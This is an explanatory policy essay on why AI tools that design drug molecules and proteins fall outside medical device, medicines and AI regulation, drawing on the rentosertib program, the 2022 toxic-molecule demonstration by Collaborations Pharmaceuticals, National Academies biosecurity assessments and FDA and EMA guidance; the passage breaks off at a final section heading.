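# Why AI Tools That Design Molecules Fall Outside Medical Device and AI Regulation

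## What molecular design tools are and how a rule comes to apply to them

A molecular design tool is software, usually a trained AI model, that proposes new molecules or biological sequences with properties its user has chosen. Drug companies use these tools to look for medicines, and academic laboratories use them to invent proteins that do not occur in nature. The output is information, either a chemical structure or a string of letters that stands for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or a protein.

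Most of the law that protects people from bad medicines and dangerous microbes applies to physical things, to the people who handle them, or to the use that a maker declares for a product. A design tool fits awkwardly into these categories, so it can go largely unregulated even though medicine and biosecurity are both heavily regulated. Software that finds a helpful compound could also propose a harmful one, as a drug company showed in 2022 when its own software proposed toxic molecules. People disagree about whether the lack of regulation is a gap or a sensible division of labour. Much depends on how a design becomes a substance and on which fact triggers a given rule.

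### Small molecules and sequences

The tools fall into two families, according to what they generate.

A small molecule is a chemical compound of low molecular weight. The drugs in most pills are small molecules, which chemists make by reacting simpler chemicals together. Proteins, DNA and RNA are far larger. They are chains of a few kinds of unit, and the order of the units is called the sequence. A laboratory that wants a newly designed protein usually orders the DNA that codes for it and puts that DNA into living cells, which then make the protein. Small molecules are made without ordering DNA, so a check on DNA orders cannot catch them.

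Generators in both families often work with molecules written as text. A notation from the 1980s turns a chemical structure into a line of characters, and a protein can be written as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid. Computational tools and language models can use such text to generate new proteins and small molecules, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report estimates that AI tools for drug discovery can produce thousands of candidate molecules in days, where researchers would probably need years. Some newer tools are biological foundation models, which are large models that developers train mainly on biological sequences or structures and that other people can adapt to many tasks.

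Rentosertib, for example, is a small molecule designed with such a tool. It is an experimental pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine developed it. One program used patient tissue data and scientific literature to rank possible drug targets, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated compounds to block that enzyme. The team gave it the enzyme's known three-dimensional structure, chose the pocket where the drug should sit, and specified a bond that the drug should form there.

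RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, is a widely used generator for proteins. It works on shape instead of text. The 2026 review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that the program starts from randomly scattered pieces of a protein's backbone and removes the randomness step by step until a realistic backbone remains. Image generators make pictures in much the same way. The user can impose conditions, such as requiring the finished protein to grip a particular target. Other software then works out a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* (Vázquez Torres, Benard Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes computer-designed proteins that bind to snake venom toxins and block them. The appeal is partly practical, because poorer countries often lack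 refrigerated transport and storage, and treatments that tolerate heat would be especially useful there, as the review *Protein design and RNA design* points out.

### From a file to a patient

Biologists who engineer living systems describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The National Academies identify "build" as the step where digital output becomes physical. Drug discovery follows a similar cycle, and much of the work on the drug rentosertib was physical.

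Insilico's chemists picked compounds from the software's proposals, partly for how easy they were to make, then synthesised them and measured how well they blocked TNIK. The early compounds bound the enzyme tightly but were poor drugs because liver preparations broke them down too fast, they dissolved badly, and they interfered with enzymes that the body uses to process other medicines. Another round of redesign and testing led to rentosertib, which the team then gave to mice and rats with fibrosis. The team took roughly 18 months to get from choosing TNIK to choosing rentosertib as the candidate for development, compared with a usual three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review.

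The design tool's work on the molecule ends there, with the choice of a candidate. Nobody has taken the drug yet.

Preclinical research covers all the stages before tests on people. Some of it is in silico, meaning done entirely by computer, and the rest happens in test tubes, cells and animals. *Step 2*, part of a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that preclinical laboratory studies must follow "good laboratory practice", a set of minimum standards for staff, facilities, equipment, written protocols and reports. These standards govern how a laboratory runs its studies but set no conditions on how anyone came up with the molecule.

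The larger legal change comes when a company wants to test the compound in humans. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the agency's role begins at that point, when the molecule "changes in legal status" and becomes a new drug under federal law. The company, called the sponsor, must file an application and then wait 30 days before starting a trial. The application covers animal studies, manufacturing, and the plans and people for the trial, but has no heading for the software that proposed the molecule. Europe has a similar requirement. EUPATI's *Step 6. Non-Clinical Safety Testing*, a training text for patients, explains that animal studies must establish a compound's safety profile before it is given to humans, and that the developer must manufacture larger amounts of it before the animal studies can begin.

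The first people to take a new drug are usually not patients. Ren and colleagues report a phase I trial of rentosertib in 78 healthy volunteers, which looked at safety and at how the body handles the drug. The phase IIa trial then enrolled 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, another 2026 review. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and the FDA's *Step 3* warns that phase II studies in general are not large enough to show whether a drug helps. Phase III is meant to answer that question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first phase III patient, and the plan is for 320 patients over 52 weeks.

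*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that AI speeds up the preclinical part, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Insilico picked the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. If that timetable holds, software will have shaped the molecule for about a year and a half of the nearly eleven years.

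Most drug candidates fail during testing. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase I, a third of those pass phase II, and 25 to 30% of those that remain pass phase III, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. A design is therefore a prediction, and the physical stages exist largely to test whether it is right.

### A design is not a physical agent

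Molecular design tools are dual use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, because users can ask for molecules with good or bad properties. But the tool's output is only a description, so someone has to make the molecule and use it before it can cause harm.

The National Academies use the term "digital–physical divide" for a difference between biological threats and other kinds of AI misuse. A fake video can do damage as soon as it exists, but a biological threat becomes real only when somebody produces a biological agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, adds that somebody would have to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it does anything, including whether it is dangerous.

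Most drug candidates fail, and many harmful designs presumably fail too, because a molecule that looks potent on a screen may do nothing in practice. The safety studies and trials that protect people who take a medicine do not prevent deliberate misuse, since a person who means harm does not file an application with the FDA. What limits that person is the skill, money, equipment, and materials needed to turn a harmful design into a harmful substance, and whichever laws apply to those.

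Some of these barriers are getting lower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, reports that AI agents can already do initial work in choosing and operating several biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a person needs. The Congressional Research Service describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. A designed molecule still has to be physically made, but these developments weaken the assumption that making it will always be slow and hard. Arguments for leaving the tools unregulated rely heavily on that assumption.

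### What brings a rule into play

Every rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. The trigger is often more informative than the rule's stated aim. A law meant to prevent biological weapons may never apply to a design tool, because its trigger never occurs while someone is designing a molecule. The question for each law or policy is therefore what triggers it, and whether a design tool, or someone using one, ever does.

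Five kinds of trigger do most of the work:

- A stated medical use: a compound becomes a new drug in US law when its sponsor wants to test whether it can diagnose or treat disease in people.
- Use in a listed sector: the EU's AI Act places heavy duties on AI systems that their makers intend for certain listed areas, such as decisions about jobs and credit.
- Public funding: a White House policy of November 2026 requires laboratories that receive federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
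- Presence on a control list: the US Federal Select Agent Program covers only certain types of biological agents and toxins.
- A physical order: under the same November policy, a request for made-to-order DNA leads the supplier to check both the customer and the sequence.

Designing a molecule is not one of these facts. A grant usually comes before the design, while an order for DNA, a listed microbe in a freezer and a clinical trial all come after it. The triggers that depend on a declared purpose could in principle apply to the design tool itself, if its developer declared a medical or high-risk purpose for it, but in practice developers offer these tools for research. A test of declared purpose will also hardly ever catch misuse. Halstead noted in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) that the AI Act's list is based on intended use, and that developers do not intend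 their tools for making weapons.

The thesis to test is that most rules are triggered by something before or after the design step, and few by the step itself. Five examples cannot establish this. The most likely counterexamples are rules that apply to an AI model because of its general abilities or the amount of computing used to train it.

Someone could accept that these tools fall outside medical device and AI regulation and still think the law is right to concentrate on physical steps, because those are easier to police and no harm happens without them. Halstead, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, makes much of this case. Good biological tools are relatively cheap to build, and their developers are scattered over many institutions and countries. Most of the leading tools were open source when he was writing, so anyone could download them and strip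 out any safeguards. A licensing rule for such software would be hard to enforce and would hinder a great deal of harmless research. On this view, DNA suppliers are a more promising place to check. The National Academies also call screening of DNA orders an important checkpoint, and an open letter to Congress in 2026 asked for it to become mandatory, along with screening of orders for the machines that make DNA. AI companies were among the signatories, and a duty on DNA suppliers would cost most of them little, though that does not make them wrong.

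Halstead wanted both mandatory screening and regular government assessments of published tools for dangerous capabilities. This was partly because screening orders depends on recognising dangerous sequences, and design tools might in future produce sequences that resemble no known pathogen. The Congressional Research Service cites a similar concern from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening software could miss novel sequences designed with AI.

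Physical checks also don't cover every case. In the United States, recipients of federal money must buy DNA from certified suppliers, but Congress has passed no general law that extends this duty to everyone else. Supplier checks don't help with small molecules, which chemists make without ordering DNA. For those, the rival view has to rely on controls over who may hold chemicals and who may ship them abroad.

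## A drug company's 2022 demonstration with toxic molecules

In the best-known case of a molecular design tool being turned toward harm, drug researchers used one to design toxic small molecules because they wanted to answer a question about their own field. Nobody made any of the molecules, and people still disagree about how much the episode proved.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. It spends much of its time predicting toxicity, because a compound that treats a disease but poisons the patient is useless as a drug. In 2020, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to give a talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems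 Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The talk was for a conference the laboratory holds every two years on new technology that might matter for the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

The researchers wrote afterwards that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us," in a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tested the possibility by setting the company's molecule generator to design harmful molecules. In less than six hours, on an old desktop computer, it proposed 40,000 molecules that the company's models predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many were new, and the models predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known agents.

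Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow the list further by computer or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown the threat was possible.

### What the company withheld and whom it told

The company presented the work at the 2021 conference. Ekins and Urbina then wrote a short commentary for the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Urbina told The Verge in March 2022, the month the article came out, that the group had debated whether to publish it. They did not want to give anyone the idea, but they had found no published discussion of the problem and thought somebody hostile would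 eventually come up with it.

The authors left the details of their method out of the article, though the peer reviewers could see them. Ekins's slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describe the review process. Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before the authors submitted it. The authors had already censored themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months, and the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors. These security checks on the text came after the exercise was over, and none of the published accounts mentions an outside check on the exercise itself.

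Officials were interested at once. Ekins lists contact with the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal body of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons invited him to a workshop on AI in chemistry. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent an invitation in August, and the FBI telephoned at some point.

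Most of the commentary's recommendations relied on goodwill. It called for scientific conferences to discuss misuse, companies to adopt a code of conduct and universities to teach more ethics, especially to computing students. It also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical reasons. Its most concrete idea was for developers to keep a model on their own servers and let users send it requests, instead of handing out the software. Ekins told Scientific American that a developer could then limit who had access and how many molecules each user could generate.

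*When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, starts from this case and argues that good intentions and better training are not enough to govern such threats. The criticism is fair, because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had good intentions and long experience, including work on Ebola and neurotoxins, yet nobody there thought of misuse until a conference organiser asked about it.

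The paper's authors moved some way toward supporting regulation. By August 2022, Ekins and Lentzos were discussing why governments should regulate machine learning software more actively, in the podcast *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022). Ekins's slides list ten recommendations, drawing on a 2023 article by the same four authors, and the last is to regulate software in industry and academia. He doesn't seem entirely comfortable with this, since he also asks in the slides whether people would use restrictions on AI for a broader attack on science.

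### How much the result showed

The demonstration showed that an ordinary drug company, with its own software and very little computing, could produce a long list of plausible poisons in a night. The list included warfare agents already known to be lethal. Listing those agents revealed nothing new, but their presence suggests that the software was proposing sensible candidates and not chemical nonsense, as Urbina argued to Chemistry World. This is decent evidence about the list as a whole, but weak evidence about any particular new molecule on it.

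All the other results were predictions. The team did not synthesise any compounds or check by computer whether the molecules could be made. A predicted toxicity estimates how a substance would behave in a living body. A weapon requires a real substance in sufficient quantity and usable form, and someone able to handle it.

Chemists and weapons scholars raised most of these points within weeks. Lisa Jarvis, in a column carried by The Japan Times (2022), judged the immediate risk minimal because a computer only generates ideas, and someone must then make and test the molecules. She quoted the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who doubted that anyone intending harm would need a new compound when old ones exist. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, told Chemistry World much the same. He added that good chemists were designing new molecules long before AI, and that existing chemical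 weapons are so toxic that more toxic ones might make no real difference.

The fullest rebuttal came from von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*. He accepted the technical claim, which he thought obvious to anyone who had worked in the field, but argued that it hardly mattered. Toxicity is only one of the many properties a weapon would need. The models cannot reliably judge whether a molecule can be made at a reasonable cost, and molecules that ought to work often fail for unforeseen reasons. He also saw no demand for new agents. He concluded that regulation would hinder many harmless researchers without stopping a determined state.

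Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory repeatedly did not work in practice. She thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon.

In interviews, Urbina conceded that the predictions were unverified, that some were certainly wrong, and that making a molecule was a further barrier. He said somebody who knew no chemistry would probably generate nothing useful. He did not expect a wave of AI-designed weapons soon and described the danger as "starting to become a possibility". But he maintained that even with many false positives, some of the new molecules might well be as potent as predicted.

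The arithmetic supports his point, up to a point. If only one prediction in a thousand were right, a list of 40,000 would still contain 40 correct ones. But nobody could tell which 40 without making and testing compounds, which is the slow part. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. That depends on whether a shortage of candidate molecules ever held weapon makers back, and most of the chemists evidently think it did not.

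One objection from 2022 has not held up well. Jarvis found it reassuring that AI had not yet been much good at inventing new drugs, and the Asimov Press essay *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* argued similarly that software that had produced no miracle cures would probably produce no apocalyptic poisons in the near term. Since then, rentosertib, a drug developed with a generative program, has reached trials in patients and given encouraging early results. But getting there took repeated rounds of synthesis and animal testing, which also supports the critics' main point about physical work.

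Drug failure rates also do not transfer neatly to poisons. Many drug candidates fail because they harm people, which would not rule out a poison. Poisons must pass other tests, as von Csefalvay points out, and there is no public data on how often AI-designed ones would pass them.

Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that he was less surprised by the finding than by the shock it caused. He argued that developers should routinely test their own software for misuse, and that the company's developers had thought of it so late showed how far behind the field was.

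### What biological design tools can and cannot do

The commentary was about small molecules, but most of the careful assessment since then has been about biology, where the worst case is much worse because an infectious agent can spread. The argument over whether designs would work is still nearly the same for both.

The National Academies report of 2025 is the most thorough public assessment. Its committee asked how much danger AI tools add to what people could already do without them, and answered separately for three kinds of misuse:

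| Misuse considered | What the committee concluded in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing molecules such as protein toxins | Existing tools can do this, but the harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools may model a few specific features; data are too thin, and the biology too complicated, for much more |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No existing tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset suitable for training one |

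The committee was therefore less reassuring about simpler tasks. It was most reassuring about a new virus, although that was also its greatest worry for the future, and least reassuring about toxins. Toxins are the closest match to what Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did, since in both cases one molecule does the damage and nothing has to replicate or spread.

The committee also found that the tools help most with generating ideas and designs, and do not necessarily make the results easier to build. It recognized that this could change, and that better tools or automated laboratories would mark a significant change if they reduced or eliminated the need for testing. It therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should lead to a new assessment. New datasets can provide early warning, because a model cannot learn a skill without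 data. For example, if somebody publishes a dataset that clearly links the genetic sequences of viruses to how much harm they do, officials should then check whether models can predict or design that harm.

In its report, the National Academies committee acknowledged a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of these tools.

Part of the reason is practical. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes a workshop the Academies held in April 2025, where James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience pointed out that nobody can make a suspect protein in a laboratory just to see whether it is an excellent weapon. Expert reviewers have to rely on opinion, and in his experience their opinions depended on their own tolerance for risk. The Collaborations team was in the same position, because Urbina did not want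 to verify his predictions.

Other participants thought there were ways around this. One said a high enough estimated chance of a very dangerous outcome is reason to stop the research without a laboratory test. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested running risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities, which would also improve the predictions.

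### Assessments from 2026 and the remaining disagreement

Part of the 2025 assessment already needs updating. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a June 2026 paper, presents a more worrying picture and cites work in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to generate new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Bacteriophages do not infect people, but the result raised concern about similar approaches to small viruses that could cause a pandemic, and it makes the committee's flat statement about new viruses look dated. The paper's other main claim is that biological models can increasingly predict results that once required laboratory and animal experiments. If that is right, the need for testing has begun to shrink, which the committee had said would be a significant development.

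The Congressional Research Service was more reserved in its November 2026 briefing, which described a split between people who expect AI to speed up the biosciences and those who play down its current abilities in the field.

Many virologists doubt the premise. In interviews reported in *Virologist Opinions*, published in 2025, some argued that nature is better than anyone at making pathogens more dangerous, and that there is little reason to expect AI to do what scientists cannot do routinely. Others could not see why an attacker would bother with AI when biology is already deadly enough. Lowe makes the same argument about chemicals. The interviewees did, however, expect the tools to improve.

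Hardly anyone disputes that the tools can propose harmful things, or that a proposal is harmless until somebody makes it. People disagree about how much trial and error it still takes to turn a proposal into a working product, and how fast that amount is shrinking. The worried side has the better case on toxins and other single molecules, because the committee itself accepted that existing tools can design them. The sceptics still have the better case on a new human virus, although the bacteriophage work has weakened it. No public experiment settles the matter, and for good reason there may never be one.

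### Which permissions the company needed

None of the published accounts mentions a licence, a permit or a notification that the law required before the company ran its software. Going through the usual triggers shows why:

- **Stated medical use.** Nobody planned to give the molecules to anyone, so there was no application to make to the FDA.
- **Use in a listed sector.** The EU's AI Act did not yet exist.
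- **Public funding.** This one was present, because grants from the US National Institutes of Health had supported the company's software. But policies on dual-use research typically focus on physical laboratory work, as the National Academies noted in announcing the 2025 workshop.
- **Control lists.** Some known agents appeared in the output, but only as structures on a screen. The declarations required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, concern chemicals that somebody makes, uses or trades.
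- **A physical order.** The company ordered nothing.

A rule based on computing power would not have helped either, because software that runs on an old desktop falls far below any threshold lawmakers have since adopted.

Urbina and his colleagues wrote that people in drug discovery are not trained to consider misuse and that "it is not even required for machine learning research". Urbina told Chemistry World that the team had looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and was surprised to find none. He told The Verge that chemists learn about the misuse of chemicals, but that machine learning had no equivalent training. The team also described commercial chemical synthesis as "poorly regulated, with few if any checks" on new and extremely toxic compounds, which makes it hard to rely on controls at that stage.

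In his later slides, Ekins calls for oversight of computer-only research that could be used for harm, and for its benefits and risks to be assessed before it starts. He also asks whether his own project, which the company alone decided to do in 2021, should have happened.

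## Medical device and medicines law: the FDA's exclusion of drug discovery

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used ordinary drug-company software in its demonstration. Neither medical device law nor medicines law normally applies while someone is designing a molecule, even though the design tool is software and its users are trying to make medicines. Device law covers some programs used in medicine, and medicines law covers drugs and the evidence companies offer for them.

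### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines what counts as a device. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, lists physical things such as instruments, machines and implants, and any "similar or related article". Any of these is a device if an official drug compendium recognises it, if it is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or if it is intended to affect the structure or functions of the body. The list does not include software, but the definition ends by excluding certain software functions, which implies that software can otherwise be a device.

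A device must also not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body. A pill does act this way, and the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* explains that such a product may be a drug instead. A designed molecule therefore counts as a drug once someone intends to treat people with it, and the software that proposed it would have to qualify as a device in its own right.

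That reason would have to be its intended use. The FDA's *Step 1*, the first page of an online questionnaire for software makers, explains intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer that intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and how it is distributed, so omitting a medical claim does not always keep a product from being a device. The first question is whether the software function is for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease in humans. If not, the result is "likely not a device".

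A molecule generator is not a medical device, because it proposes compounds to chemists and takes in no information about any patient. People do buy these tools hoping to treat disease with the results, and Insilico Medicine's generator produced a compound for a lung disease, so its purpose was treatment in a loose sense. But on that reading a microscope in a drug company's laboratory would also be a medical device. The compound is what treats the disease, and the law already classes the compound as a drug. This is an inference, because neither the statute nor the FDA's questionnaire mentions design tools, but the looser reading seems unlikely to prevail.

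The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) explicitly includes software in its definition of a medical device, which covers any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a specific medical purpose. These purposes include diagnosis, treatment and "investigation" of "a physiological or pathological process". A program that looks for the enzymes behind a disease could be described in almost those words.

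Tools that design molecules fall outside European medical device law partly because of their intended purpose, which the law defines as the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. This definition depends more on paperwork than the American one does. Developers generally offer design tools for research.

The other obstacle is a set of five questions in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025). The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. Manufacturers take the questions in order:

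| Question | Answer for a tool that proposes drug candidates |
|---|---|
| Is it software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data? | Yes |
| Is it an accessory to a device, software that drives a device, or one of the non-medical products that the regulation also covers? | No |
| Does it do more than store, archive, transmit or simply search data? | Yes, it generates new structures or sequences |
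| Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? | No, so the regulation does not apply |
| Does it meet the definition of medical device software? | The question does not arise |

Software with clearly medical content can fail the question about individual patients. The group's examples include medical atlases, generic treatment pathways and programs meant only for epidemiological studies. A program that proposes a compound nobody has made yet has even less connection to an individual patient.

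The regulation also sorts device software into risk classes under Rule 11. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa, the second lowest. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule puts "all other software" in class I, but this includes only software that already meets the definition of a device.

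Danger therefore affects a device's class but not whether something is a device. Under the Coordination Group's 2019 guidance, the risk of harm to patients, users or anyone else from software used in healthcare is not a criterion for device status. The group kept that sentence when it revised the guidance in June 2025, partly to mention AI by name. A design tool with no medical purpose stays outside device law however dangerous its output might be.

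### The FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence

Medicines law regulates drugs, so it also governs the evidence companies offer for them. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) applies when a company uses an AI model to produce information meant to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its examples include predicting how a drug moves through the body and reducing the number of toxicity studies in animals.

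The central idea is credibility, by which the FDA means trust in a model's performance, backed by evidence, for one particular context of use. The context of use is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a particular question. The agency is not proposing to approve models in general, and a model could be credible for one job and not for another. It recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
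2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

Model risk depends on how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in the earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The risk is high because the decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of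 them to check that each contains the right volume. A wrong volume would have serious consequences, but the risk is medium because the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch.

The rating determines how much information the FDA may request. It may request very little for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may request the architecture, the parameters, the data used for training and tuning, the reasons for choosing that type of model, and more.

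The FDA excludes drug discovery from the scheme in the scope section and again in a footnote. In the footnote, it concedes that a drug's life cycle generally includes discovery, then defines the term without it. It gives no reason. The sentence in the scope section also excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as drafting documents, in ways that "do not impact patient safety". Although the wording is easy to misread, that phrase describes only the efficiency uses, so the FDA has not claimed that discovery has no effect on patients. In another footnote, the agency says it is not addressing when an AI model is itself a device.

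A July 2026 copy of the US health department's database lists the FDA's guidance as a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would consist of recommendations, so the word "exclusion" slightly overstates what the FDA has done. It has chosen not to give advice about drug discovery in this guidance, but it has not exempted discovery from any legal duty. The legal duties apply to the drug, starting with the application that a company must file before testing it on people.

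### Europe's reason for a light touch

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, did address discovery. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) states that AI in discovery can have low regulatory impact "if non-optimal performance only affects the developer".

If the results become part of the evidence for regulatory review, however, the developer should follow the principles for non-clinical development, meaning the laboratory and animal stage. It should also check its models and data for bias, including bias against people whose genes or physical traits differ from the majority's. These recommendations cover a case that the FDA's wording leaves unclear, in which a company builds a model for discovery and later relies on its predictions in an application. The FDA advises companies that are unsure about the scope to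 contact it early.

EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, quoted and endorsed the sentence about discovery in its comments on the draft EMA paper. It considers AI uses outside the agency's remit if they affect neither a medicine's balance of benefit and risk nor a regulatory decision. An industry body would be expected to take this position, but it is also a fair description of a medicines agency's role.

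The EMA brings design software into medicines regulation in one situation, when AI is used to tailor treatment to an individual. Its list of ways to do this includes "de novo design of product variants", meaning new versions of a medicine. The agency treats the safety and efficacy of the medicine together with the AI application as a matter for medicines regulation. This makes sense because a variant designed for one patient may never go through its own long series of trials. Such a tool would also be much more likely to meet the Coordination Group's test of benefiting individual patients. This use is the clearest case in either agency's documents of medicines rules applying to the design step itself, but it is a small and unusual one.

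The FDA's drug and biologics centres have since worked with the EMA on ten short joint principles, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The principles were published on 14 January 2026 and are not formal guidance, as McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* points out. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) has much in common with the FDA's draft. Among other things, both call for a clear context of use for each model, documentation of where its data came from, and continued checks on its performance after it goes into use.

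The principles concern AI that generates or analyses evidence in phases "including nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing, and manufacturing", a list that does not name discovery. The first principle, that AI should align with "ethical and human-centric values", applies to the same evidence-producing systems as the other nine, though its wording might seem wide enough to cover misuse. The EU's AI Act is unlikely to add much, since most AI uses in the medicines lifecycle will not qualify as high-risk, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

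### One toxicity model, three uses

Suppose a company has a model that predicts how likely a compound is to damage the liver at a given dose. The law treats the model in three different ways, depending on what someone does with the prediction.

**Choosing a patient's dose.** The company adds the patient's age, weight and blood results as inputs and sells the software to hospitals, which use it to set doses of a cancer drug. In the EU this software is a medical device. The Coordination Group counts software that calculates a specific patient's drug dose as a device and gives chemotherapy as an example. A wrong dose could kill the patient, which would probably put the software in class III. The group also warns that adding a function can turn ordinary software into a device, so the company could not avoid regulation by arguing that the model began as a laboratory tool.

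In the United States the software is for treating disease, so it is a device unless an exemption applies. Congress created one in 2016 for some programs that support clinical decisions. There are four conditions, of which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the first and Haynes Boone's *A new era for clinical decision support software* (2026) the other three:

- The software does not process medical images or signals from certain instruments.
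- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for this model to meet. If a doctor sees a number and cannot check how the model produced it, the exemption probably does not apply. The FDA's interpretation of the conditions has also been changing. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, replaced a version that was about three weeks old.

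If the model sets doses in a clinical trial, medicines regulators also become involved. The EMA often considers AI analysis in early trials low risk, but it regards dosing as a high risk to patients even then. If the EMA has not already qualified the method for that use, it may request the full architecture, training data and development logs. Approval as a medical device may not be enough for use in a trial.

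**Supporting a safety claim.** The company uses the model to argue that a new compound is unlikely to harm the liver at the starting dose of its first human trial. The software does not guide any individual's care, so it is not a device under the Coordination Group's test. But the claim informs a regulatory decision, so the FDA's seven steps apply. If the prediction is the company's only evidence for the claim, the model's influence is high, and the risk is high because a mistake could injure volunteers. If animal studies provide most of the evidence, the model has less influence and the risk falls, as it did with the vials of Drug B. When predictions shape a first trial in humans, the EMA may also expect the company to test the model on new data and to specify its analyses in advance.

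In this case, the EMA holds the company that runs the trial or applies for approval responsible for whether every model and dataset it uses is fit for purpose. The company remains responsible even if it bought the model from a software firm.

For example, a chemist might use a model to rank several thousand proposed compounds by predicted safety, then make the top twenty. No patient is involved, so the model is not a medical device. The company has made no claim to a regulator, so the FDA's draft guidance does not apply. If the model is poor, the company has wasted its chemists' time, which fits the EMA's description of a low-impact use. The company does not have to tell either agency about the model.

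The laboratory use would get the same legal treatment even if the chemist had a harmful purpose. Device law applies based on the intent of the software's maker, not the user's, and the medicines guidance applies based on whether a prediction goes to a regulator.

### What later testing catches

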